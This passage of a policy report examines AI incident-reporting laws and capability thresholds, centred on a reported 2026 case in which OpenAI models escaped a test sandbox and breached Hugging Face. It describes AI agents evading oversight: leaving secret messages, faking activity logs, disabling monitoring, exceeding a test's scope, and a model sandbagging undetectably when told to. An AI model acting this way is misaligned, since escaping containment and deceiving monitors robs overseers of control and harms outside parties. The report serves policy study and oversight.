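Some experts thought OpenAI had crossed the threshold before Astra. Two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased system, had carried out the attack on Hugging Face in July. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said the models seemed to qualify on a plain reading of the policy (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*). He said they had worked on their own over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI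 read the policy in much the same way.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about whether the models met the threshold. In August it said it had assessed previous models, including Sol, as High rather than Critical.

Johnson acknowledged that the policy left room for argument. One condition requires attacks using flaws "of all severity levels", and the models may not have exploited the most severe kind, such as a flaw that gives an attacker control of an operating system. The critics have a stronger case under the condition that covers carrying out a new attack from a broad goal, but that depends on whether Hugging Face was a "hardened" target and whether the attack was "novel", and the policy's definition doesn't settle either question.

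Later tests support OpenAI's rating of Sol. In 22 challenges based on software like that in OpenAI's own systems, Sol succeeded once and Astra ten times. But the tests did not cover the unreleased model that took part in the attack, and outsiders could not test that model. A regulator could not have assessed it either without the power to demand the model or its test records.

### One hazard, several definitions

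Developers also set their thresholds at different levels. The table compares five threshold definitions for biological weapons as of December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026.

| Developer | Who gets help | What the model helps them do | Baseline in the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds | Make or obtain a weapon, and use it | None given |
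| OpenAI (High) | Novices with basic relevant training | Create a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Groups with low to medium resources | Cause more expected harm, at severe scale | No generative AI |
| Microsoft (High) | People with a science education, or experts | Known threats for the less skilled, new ones for experts | None given |
| Magic | Non-experts, or experts | A pandemic agent for non-experts, a new threat for experts | None given |

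If each company notified the government at its own threshold, officials could receive a notice about a model from one developer and none about an identical model from another. For example, a model that made it much easier for a science graduate to produce ricin, a known poison, but offered no help with anything contagious would probably cross OpenAI's and Microsoft's thresholds but not Magic's, because ricin can't cause a pandemic. Google DeepMind would have to estimate how many people might die to decide whether the model crossed its threshold.

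Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on the baseline it is compared with. If a company compared each model only with the one before it, ten small improvements could add up to a dangerous ability without any model crossing the threshold. OpenAI avoids this problem by using a fixed baseline of 2021.

### Counting computation instead

Legislators have mostly avoided these arguments by using compute thresholds. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains their appeal. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data, needs scarce chips and a lot of energy, so regulators can see who is doing it. Performance also improves fairly predictably as developers use more computation and data. A compute threshold therefore gives early warning and places the burden on a few large companies.

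But developers also improve their models after pretraining. One way is to let a model "reason" for longer before it answers, which takes computation when someone uses the model rather than when the company trains it. The EU's threshold counts only the computation used in training, and Caputo thinks its wording would have to be read quite broadly to cover these gains.

Astra illustrates how much a model's performance can depend on the time and subordinate agents it is given. In OpenAI's expert trials, it could use up to 64 subordinate agents, and the complete browser attack took 41 hours. The same model might well have failed if it had worked alone for ten minutes, even though its total training compute would have been the same.

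Caputo wrote the essay when leading companies were reportedly disappointed with the results of larger pretraining runs, and it asks what would happen if that approach stopped working. Even if pretraining keeps producing better models, regulators who rely on a compute threshold will miss any capability developers add by running those models for longer.

Developers also keep learning to do more with less. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The time it takes for the requirement to fall tenfold, from 10^26 operations to 10^25, is

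log(10) ÷ log(yearly factor),

which is about 2.1 years at the slow end of the range and under seven months at the fast end. A legislature that updated its threshold every two years might keep pace in the slow case, but in the fast case it would be hopelessly late.

Compute thresholds are still a reasonable way to decide which companies to watch. They say little about which of those companies' models is dangerous.

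### Models that underperform on tests

Capability evaluations assume that a model is performing as well as it can. But a model might recognise that it is being tested and hold back, which researchers call sandbagging. To check whether Astra could do this, OpenAI told it to underperform. The company found that if the model did so secretly, OpenAI "would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

Astra underperformed because OpenAI told it to, so this doesn't show that it held back in the tests that decided its rating. Holding back would hardly matter for hacking, because Astra reached the highest threshold anyway. It would matter more where a low score reassured the company, as with the Critical threshold for biology. As models get better at hiding their abilities, tests that find no dangerous abilities will become weaker evidence that there are none.

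### Why most notices could be false alarms

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms if the danger is rare. Suppose that developers test 200 versions of their models in a year and four are dangerous. The test catches 90% of the dangerous versions and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. On average, officials would receive

0.9 × 4 = 3.6 true notices and 0.1 × 196 = 19.6 false ones.

That makes about 23 notices, of which fewer than four, or about 16%, correctly identify a dangerous model.

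A stricter trigger would reduce the false alarms. Suppose it wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless versions but caught only half of the dangerous ones. Officials would receive about four notices, half of them correct, and two dangerous versions would go unreported.

They could also keep the loose trigger and run a second test on every version it flagged. The last row of the table shows the result if the second test is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent of the first test's.

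| Approach | True alarms | False alarms | Dangerous versions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose trigger | 3.6 | 19.6 | 0.4 |
| Strict trigger | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Loose trigger, then a second test | 3.2 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

The loose trigger catches 1.6 more dangerous versions than the strict one but raises 17.6 more false alarms, or 11 for each extra catch. It is worth using if missing a dangerous version is more than 11 times as bad as checking a false alarm, which is almost certainly true for a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

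The second test leaves no more false alarms than the strict trigger and misses far fewer dangerous versions. But someone has to run it about 23 times a year, and the two tests must be independent. If both use questions that the model saw in training, the second will probably repeat the first one's mistakes. In one hacking test, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then succeeded by recalling a different flaw that was already public. Astra might have passed a second test built from old flaws the same way.

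### How officials judged the same outbreaks

The World Health Organization has used a deliberately loose trigger for years. Under the International Health Regulations, a few diseases, such as smallpox, are always notifiable. For anything else, national officials consider four questions:

1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
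4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to at least two is yes, the country must notify the WHO.

*Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) tested this rule on 175 past events. An investigator applied the four questions using only what people knew at the time, and three experts judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern. The rule caught 44 of the 46 that were, but it also flagged 80 of the other 129, so just over a third of the notices would have been correct. The researchers thought this acceptable as long as countries sent few notices, because missing a serious outbreak would be much worse than checking a harmless one.

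That study used one investigator, so it could not show whether different countries would make the same decision. Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues tested this in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* by sending descriptions of ten fictitious events to the offices responsible for notifying the WHO. Officials from 142 countries replied between November 2009 and January 2010.

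For six of the events, between 76% and 91% of countries said they would notify. Countries were nearly evenly split on the other four, with 54% to 60% choosing the more popular answer. A panel of seven experts thought four of the events did not need reporting, but only about half of the countries agreed. The experts could not agree about an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, which rarely infects people.

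Officials in 64% of countries also broke the two-question rule at least once, either by not reporting an event that met two conditions or by reporting one that didn't. Such violations made up 15% of all decisions.

Countries tended to agree on whether an event was serious when common sense was enough to decide, as with heavy arsenic contamination of drinking water. They disagreed about a moderate rise in dengue fever, because the rule doesn't say how large a rise must be to count as serious. Edelstein and colleagues found a similar pattern. The investigator's answers about travel and trade restrictions matched the experts' judgments in hindsight for 96% of events, but the answers about seriousness matched for only about 50%.

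AI thresholds rely heavily on words like "meaningful", "significant" and "hardened", which leave as much room for disagreement as "serious" does. Developers would probably agree more often if they were asked whether a model had, without human help, produced a working attack on the current version of a named browser. A regulator would still need a general test alongside such questions, as with biology's lists of pathogens.

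The survey probably understates how much people will disagree about AI. All 142 countries read the same short descriptions and answered anonymously, with nothing at stake. AI developers will each have different evidence, and deciding to notify could delay a product.

### Notices before the threshold

Several researchers have proposed sending notices in stages, starting well before a model becomes dangerous. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) has the most detailed version. It would divide each dangerous ability into "precursory capabilities", simpler skills that a model must have first, and arrange these in zones leading up to a red line. The paper compares this to burglary, where a thief must be able to hold the tools before learning to pick locks, and pick locks before breaking into a vault.

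The worked example is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developer doesn't share. The early zones include the model's ability to reason about itself and the people who oversee it. Later zones include the ability to lie about its goals during tests, and then to do so under close supervision. A developer would notify a government AI safety institute as soon as it found one of these abilities in testing, without waiting for the model's release.

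The main advantage of testing for precursors is time. Because a model can't become dangerous without them, a good test should rarely miss a dangerous model. But many harmless models will have the same skills. If half of the 200 versions in the earlier example had a precursor, officials would receive 100 notices to find four dangerous models. Today's leading models can already reason about themselves, so officials would learn almost nothing from notices about the earliest zone.

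Stages also help only if models pass through them slowly enough for someone to notice. Astra solved ten times as many of OpenAI's 22 break-out challenges as Sol. Models that improve that quickly could pass through several stages between rounds of tests.

Pistillo and Stix discuss three other costs:

- **Leaks.** A detailed notice could show hostile groups what is possible. They propose stricter secrecy as a model approaches the red line, with security clearances for some company staff if necessary.
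- **Racing.** Rivals who learn of a company's progress might cut corners to catch up. A safety institute doesn't compete with developers, so it can keep the information confidential.
- **Legal liability.** Developers may fear that someone will use their notices against them in court. Most safety institutes have no regulatory powers, which should make companies more candid. The EU's AI Office does have such powers, so Pistillo and Stix suggest separating the staff who receive notices from those who enforce the law, or protecting companies that report in good faith.

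Under a more modest proposal by Ball and Kokotajlo, a developer would confirm only that a model in development had achieved a specific capability. This would reveal less to a spy, but officials would also have less information to act on.

OpenAI's two statements about Astra amounted to a simple graded system, with a warning in August and a confirmed finding in September. A law could copy this without dividing every ability into zones. Developers would send a short notice when they could no longer rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, and a fuller one if they confirmed that it had. They should also have to withdraw the first notice if later tests showed the model was below the threshold. Most early warnings would probably be false, and without withdrawals, open cases would accumulate and officials couldn't tell which still mattered.

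## What happened when AI incidents tested the reporting laws in 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during internal testing. California's reporting law had been in force for more than six months, but state officials said it did not require a report of the break-in. In a separate case, an OpenAI agent breached a health data portal, and the Australian government found out roughly three months late. A watchdog group twice accused OpenAI of breaking California's law, but neither complaint had led to a publicly announced fine by early December.

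The reporting trigger was too narrow in the first case, the news came late in the second, and a possible breach of duty went unpunished in the third. These failures need different remedies. A broader definition of a reportable incident would have covered the Hugging Face incident, but it wouldn't make a slow company report sooner. Larger fines wouldn't help where a company has no duty to report.

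### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs a public platform where developers share AI models and data, announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the attack without outside help, and that OpenAI traced the attack to its own testing only days later.

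On July 21 OpenAI said that the attackers were its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. During a test of their hacking skills, the models had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers.

A spokesperson said OpenAI had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, so some officials may have known more than the public did. But the public learned of the attack because the victim noticed it and spoke first.

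The San Francisco news outlet Mission Local reported that OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, about two months before Hugging Face's announcement. If companies had been required to report escapes from a test environment, whether or not they harmed anyone, officials could have been warned before the attack, but only if OpenAI had recognised what the irregular activity meant.

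### Why California did not require a report

California's SB 53 requires developers to report four categories of "critical safety incident". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applied the definition to the Hugging Face case soon after OpenAI's announcement. It found that three categories required harm that had not occurred and that it was doubtful whether the fourth applied.

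| Category | How it fits the Hugging Face case | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals model weights, and death or injury results | No death or injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Damage was far below 50 deaths or $1 billion | No |
| The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results | OpenAI arguably lost control, but no death or injury followed | No |
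| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Each element is open to dispute | Possibly |

The deception category has three elements, and an incident must meet all of them.

To meet this element, the model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might just have used every available means to solve the task, since public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an independent report on the incident. METR found that agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log is a clear way to deceive whoever monitors it, so this element now looks satisfied.

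The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED understood the law to exclude the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading fits the wording better. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment, and apparently did not expect its models to attack a real company. The exclusion would apply more naturally to a test in April, in which a researcher asked an early version of Mythos, an Anthropic model, to escape from a closed system and send a message. Even then, Mythos went further than asked and built its own route to the wider internet.

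Finally, the incident must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest element to satisfy, because the attack caused limited financial damage and no physical injury. It seems reasonable to argue that a billion-dollar attack on, say, a payments system looks more likely once a model has attacked an outside company without instructions. But a company's lawyer could reject that argument in good faith, and the company is the first to decide whether the incident meets the requirement.

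Arnold and Llerena's broader criticism is that SB 53 gets the order wrong. It requires a company to decide whether a model deceived anyone or whether the danger has increased before it has to report anything. Officials often need more information to judge those questions, and reports are meant to provide it.

#### The state's answer

California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, agreed that SB 53 did not apply. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told a state hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. METR had not yet published its findings about the faked logs, so the case for the deception category was weaker than it is now.

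A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". Some threshold is reasonable, because AI companies suffer phishing attacks and stolen passwords like other companies, and a state office would gain little from hearing about each one. But a law can easily separate attacks on an AI company from attacks by its models, and a rule limited to the second group would have covered the Hugging Face incident without including routine security problems.

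At the hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Because the reports are confidential, outsiders who see no sign of them can't tell whether companies had nothing to report or failed to report an incident.

#### What a report would have added

Even if SB 53 had applied, OpenAI could have complied by filing a report of a few sentences. Its public statement probably contained more information.

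Arnold and Llerena write that a useful report would explain how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the models had, how long OpenAI took to detect the breach, and whether it had seen similar incidents before. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigated with OpenAI's permission, but only for the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded. Neither the law nor the voluntary inquiry therefore gave the state a complete account.

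### A better trigger

Under Arnold and Llerena's proposal, loss of control or deception would trigger a report, but neither would be required. Companies would also report events that were unexpected, indicated advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or exposed failures of safety or security. A company busy containing an incident could send a simple notice first and provide the details later in a full report.

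This would catch far more than SB 53 does, but words such as "unexpected" and "advanced" would produce the same disagreements that scientists have had over risky experiments. A regulator could reduce these disagreements by adding a few clearly defined events to the list. For example, it could require developers to report any case where a model gained unauthorised access to someone else's computer system. OpenAI would have struggled to argue that the Hugging Face incident fell outside that rule.

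The two bills in Congress would also have done better than SB 53. The FRONTIER Act covers any loss of control, even if no one is injured. If OpenAI first reasonably believed on July 21 that a loss of control had occurred, its report would have been due by July 24. Representative Moran's bill covers models that try to evade oversight, but only if the Commerce Department has designated them. It would have given OpenAI until July 28. Either bill might have required an earlier report if OpenAI's staff had understood the problem before July 21.

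A broader trigger would mean more reports, but perhaps not an unmanageable number. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI officials told his office they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Even if each case had led to a report, the total would be less than a third of the 282 reports that the select agent programme received in 2024. But handling reports from several companies at that rate would require a properly staffed office, which the select agent programme has had two decades to build.

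### Would the vetoed bill have covered it?

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had tried to pass a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required large AI developers to assess whether their models could cause mass death or cripple public infrastructure, undergo annual outside audits, and have a way to shut their models down. Eight of California's members of Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom to reject it, calling its concerns "hypothetical", and he vetoed it that September.

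"I believe this incident would have been covered by SB 1047," Wiener told Mission Local, citing the bill's several triggers. The bill's text supports him fairly well. It defined a reportable incident as one that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Qualifying incidents included a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested and a critical failure of the developer's controls.

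But OpenAI could still have argued that the attack did not "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, much as it could argue about catastrophic risk under SB 53. SB 1047 would have made a report much more likely by removing the injury conditions, but not certain, because it still required a judgement about future danger.

A report on the attack would also have come too late to protect Hugging Face. The audits might have helped more, since an auditor could have examined the test environment beforehand. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI similarly argued that the bill could have led to mandatory audits and measures to prevent loss of control.

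Newsom's office replied that Wiener's supporters were ignoring SB 53, which the governor signed the year after he vetoed SB 1047. His spokesperson said the law was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The office defended starting with a narrower law but didn't dispute that SB 1047 might have covered the attack. In his veto message, Newsom had warned that by focusing on the largest and most expensive models, SB 1047 could give the public "a false sense of security". That concern has some merit, but the models in this case came from one of the largest developers, the group the bill was meant to cover.

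SB 53 became weaker as it moved through the legislature. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, its supporters dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, leaving a state department to recommend changes to the legislature each year. California therefore had no regulator that could quickly correct the law once its gaps became obvious. In *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying.

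### Incidents that came to light late

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

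A government in this position is a victim as well as a regulator. It has to find out what the agent saw, close the route it used and decide whether to warn the public. A three-month delay can interfere with all three tasks, even if it matters little to someone collecting evidence for a future law.

Whether such a report is legally late depends on when the reporting period starts. In California and New York, it starts only once the developer knows of the incident or has good reason to believe that one has occurred. A company that breached a system in June but only found out in September could therefore meet a 72-hour deadline while reporting three months after the breach. Shorter deadlines would speed up reporting only by companies that already knew about a breach. Getting earlier reports from the rest would require better monitoring and a rule that encouraged them to look for breaches.

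Mission Local also reported that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident, and the public heard about it months later, when Reuters linked it to the company. Within days of OpenAI's announcement in July, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed incidents in which their own AI systems had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems.

SB 53 covered none of these cases, according to Mission Local. The timing suggests that publicity prompted at least some of the disclosures, although OpenAI's announcement may also have led the other companies to search their records. Either way, officials who relied on voluntary announcements would have learned about several incidents at once, after the best time to respond had passed.

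### Two complaints about broken promises

SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. This is part of what Ziosi calls a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies choose their own safety practices and public bodies check their claims. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has twice accused OpenAI of failing to meet its obligations under this approach. Both complaints bear on whether the state will enforce the law's other duties, though neither is about a failure to report an incident.

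The first complaint came in February, after OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model the company had rated "High" for hacking ability. The Midas Project said OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people or hiding its abilities, and that the company did not appear to have put them in place.

OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the company admitted its wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure this autonomy. OpenAI relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgement.

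That makes the complaint hard to resolve. A regulator would have to interpret OpenAI's policy and then decide whether the model had an ability that nobody could measure well. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

The September complaint is simpler. In a framework published in May, OpenAI promised to assess each new model in four areas, including loss of control, and to assign it a risk tier from one to three in each. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) found no such tiers in the safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project therefore alleged at least three violations.

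OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had published assessments under its older Preparedness Framework, which it described as the foundation of its approach. But that framework does not assess loss of control, according to the Midas Project, so those assessments don't fully replace the missing ratings.

An official could check most of this complaint by reading the framework and the three safety reports. The main uncertainty is whether OpenAI assigned the tiers internally without publishing them, which might satisfy one promise but break another. The attorney general could probably find out with one document request. If the state doesn't act on a complaint this easy to check, companies may reasonably doubt that it would pursue a disputed incident report.

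### The attorney general's lawsuit

*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. His office sent subpoenas, legally binding demands for evidence. He alleges that OpenAI answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

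Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, almost four months after the company named its models. He sued under public nuisance law and California's Unfair Competition Law, which bars unfair and unlawful business practices. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports his central claims that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored signs that its agents had escaped.

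These claims don't depend on a missing incident report, so Bonta can pursue them even though the emergency office thought SB 53 did not apply. The investigation also appears to have produced information that the reporting law had not, including that there were more than 80 losses of control. But Bonta got only part of the record, even with subpoenas, if his account of OpenAI's answers is right.

The state wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices, give up profits from the conduct and repay people who lost money. It is also asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalties would come to

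80 × $2,500 = $200,000,

which is a fifth of the maximum fine for a single breach of SB 53. A court might count far more violations, for example one for every customer whom OpenAI misled. But unless it does, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter much more than the penalties.

OpenAI told the Associated Press that the lawsuit seemed to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta support the claim that other companies have had similar problems, but they don't show whether OpenAI misled people about its own safeguards, an allegation the court has yet to decide.

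The lawsuit also mentions an incident that may fit SB 53's reporting requirement better than the Hugging Face incident did. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The agents were apparently doing ordinary work, so OpenAI would find it harder to invoke the law's exclusion for evaluations. It could still dispute whether the agents had used deception and whether the incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

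### Attempts to change the law

On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had declined to support until after Governor Newsom signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents.

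OpenAI proposed a fairly narrow definition of those incidents, covering conduct that could get past another organisation's security and "compromise the third party's confidential information". This definition would probably include the attacks on Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, but it would not cover agents that disabled OpenAI's own monitoring, or a model that escaped its test environment without touching anyone else's data.

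The request also addresses only part of the flaw in SB 53. The law already applies to some incidents involving internal use, and its injury conditions would have excluded the Hugging Face attack even if OpenAI had released the models months earlier. Extending the law to training would do little unless legislators also changed what counts as an incident.

The legislative session was in its final days, and it ended with the definition unsettled. On September 18, the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked state agencies for advice on expanding the definition to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, points out that the order also revived parts of the bill that Newsom had vetoed, including a "kill switch" for the most advanced models.

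The agencies' recommendations followed on November 18. They included broader incident reporting, mandatory outside oversight and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Developers did not have to follow these proposals.

At an October hearing on SB 53, Bauer-Kahan said legislators would introduce a "comprehensive" package once the legislature returned, according to Leathley's *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (2026). On December 7, senators introduced bills that would require emergency shutdown plans and pause work on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). A bill called the Assure Act would place outside auditors in major AI companies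 and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development, according to Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026).

Newsom, who leaves office in January, plans an order that would let agencies prepare to carry out new AI rules before the legislature passes them (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). The order could shorten the wait after a bill becomes law, but it can't create a duty to report in the meantime, so a second attack like the one on Hugging Face would still be judged against the same four categories.

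## Why do people and governments hold back reports?

Companies and governments often hold back bad news because they expect reporting it to hurt them more than staying silent. Fines alone rarely change this, since the chance of getting caught may be low and silence can save a lot of money. A duty to report what they know also gives them a reason not to find out. Some of the best evidence comes from disease outbreaks, where countries seem to have reported less when reporting led to restrictions and more when it brought them vaccines.

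### When silence pays

Suppose that a company has a finding it ought to report. Let C be the cost of reporting it, p the chance that someone discovers the company's silence, F the fine, and L the other losses that discovery would bring. If the company cares only about money, withholding pays when

C > p × (F + L).

Take a 20% chance of discovery and a fine of $1 million, the maximum in New York for a first violation. Ignoring other losses, the expected fine is

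0.2 × $1 million = $200,000.

If withholding saves $50 million, the fine would have to reach

$50 million ÷ 0.2 = $250 million

before reporting cost the company no more than silence. A saving of $50 million is plausible for a large developer. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so delaying a major product by even a few weeks could easily cost that much.

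California's and New York's fines for a first violation wouldn't deter this company even if discovery were certain. Fines under Representative Moran's bill, at the maximum of $2 million a day, would reach $250 million after 125 days without a report. Fines under the FRONTIER Act would take 250 days to reach that amount. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of turnover, exceeds $250 million for any company with turnover above about $8.3 billion.

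Many other governments have no comparable penalty. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 27 provisions that require or recommend reports on serious AI incidents. Only three set both a deadline and a consequence for failing to report, and two of those originated in the EU.

Raising the fine is only one way to change the calculation:

| Situation | Fine needed to make reporting worthwhile |
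|---|---|
| 20% chance of discovery, reporting costs $50 million | $250 million |
| Chance of discovery rises to 80% | $62.5 million |
| Cost of reporting falls to $5 million | $25 million |
| Both | $6.25 million |

A legislature that can't pass enormous fines could therefore still do a lot by making reports cheaper to send and silence easier to detect.

### Reputation, lawsuits and conscience

Other losses can matter much more than the fine. Texas A&M's suspension hurt it more than its $1 million penalty, and EcoHealth lost its federal funding. In the example above, a $1 million fine would be enough if discovery also cost the company $249 million in lost customers, lawsuits and suspended work.

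But an honest report can bring some of the same losses. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that a company that reports incidents may get a reputation for building unsafe systems. Arnold and Llerena point out that companies that volunteer information also face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. Suppose lawsuits would cost a company $100 million whether it confessed or got caught, and it had a 20% chance of getting caught if it stayed silent. Silence would then cost $20 million on average, $80 million less than confessing. Liability encourages reporting only if courts treat concealment much more harshly than the original mistake.

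The formula also treats a company as a single person who cares only about money. In reality, an engineer may feel a professional duty to report something that a lawyer would rather keep quiet, and many people do report at some cost to themselves. Staff who might speak out also raise the chance of discovery. If 20 employees know about a finding and each has an independent 2% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one will is

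1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%.

Executives can lower that chance by telling fewer people, which also leaves fewer people able to fix the problem.

### A reason not to look

Most reporting duties begin when a company knows something or has good reason to believe it. A company can avoid such a duty by never finding out, which doesn't require lying. Suppose a test has a 10% chance of revealing a dangerous ability, and reporting the result would cost $50 million. Running the test then has an expected reporting cost of $5 million, on top of the price of the test itself. Skipping it avoids both costs without breaking any reporting rule.

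Arnold and Llerena warn that if a law requires reports only when a company assesses risk, and doesn't say what an assessment must include, the company has an incentive to assess risk badly or not at all. California's quarterly summaries have this weakness, because they cover "any" assessment of risk from internal use and a company that makes none has nothing to summarise.

A developer could also do any of the following:

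- **Test less.** Astra needed 41 hours to complete OpenAI's browser attack. A developer that stopped every test after ten hours would have recorded a failure.
- **Test later.** A company could use a model internally for months and schedule the most worrying tests just before release.
- **Set its own threshold higher.** Developers write their own safety frameworks, so a company could require a model to do more before counting it as dangerous.

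Each of these choices can have an innocent explanation. Long tests are expensive, and early versions of a model change quickly, so an official would struggle to prove that a company was avoiding bad news.

The incentive also affects what people write down. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes common legal advice against putting dangers in writing, since an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers after a cyberattack, and keep investigators' findings secret so that they can't become evidence of negligence. Other companies then don't learn how the attack worked.

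Developers do have good reasons to test. They need to know what they are selling, and a disaster would hurt them far more than a delay. OpenAI tested Astra at length and published alarming results when no American law required it to. The incentive not to find out probably matters most for optional tests, such as an extra week of testing by outside experts when a launch date is close.

Legislators can weaken the incentive by tying the duty to something a company can't avoid knowing, such as the date or how much computation it has used. They can also require certain tests at certain times. Bommasani and colleagues suggest instead that a developer could be exempt from some mandatory reports if it did enough testing before release and published a summary. That would encourage testing, but officials would no longer hear about some of the failures that the tests had missed, which are often the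 most informative.

### What happens to countries that report outbreaks

Governments have faced the same problem with infectious diseases since at least 1851, when the first international sanitary conference tried to reconcile cholera control with open trade. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* describes the principles that followed, under which countries would notify each other of disease and limit health measures that harmed trade.

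Countries often broke both halves of this bargain. Under the 1969 International Health Regulations, they frequently failed to report diseases and routinely imposed excessive restrictions on trade and travel, according to *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*. The same paper says that China feared disclosure would damage its economy and foreign trade early in the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003. China had no duty to report SARS because the old rules covered only a few long-known diseases. But the WHO could also learn about the outbreak from unofficial sources, which reduced what a government could gain by hiding it.

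The International Health Regulations adopted in 2005 cover any event that might become an international emergency, and let the WHO use unofficial reports and ask governments to verify them. The 24-hour deadline for notifying the WHO starts only when a country's officials have assessed the event, so a government that investigates slowly can notify the WHO weeks after the first cases and still meet it.

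Many countries were also poorly equipped to detect outbreaks. In November 2014, 64 countries told the WHO that they had the basic public health capacities the rules require, 81 asked for more time, and 48 did not reply. Some lacked money, but a government that expects to suffer for reporting outbreaks also has less reason to pay for detecting them.

#### Ebola and COVID-19

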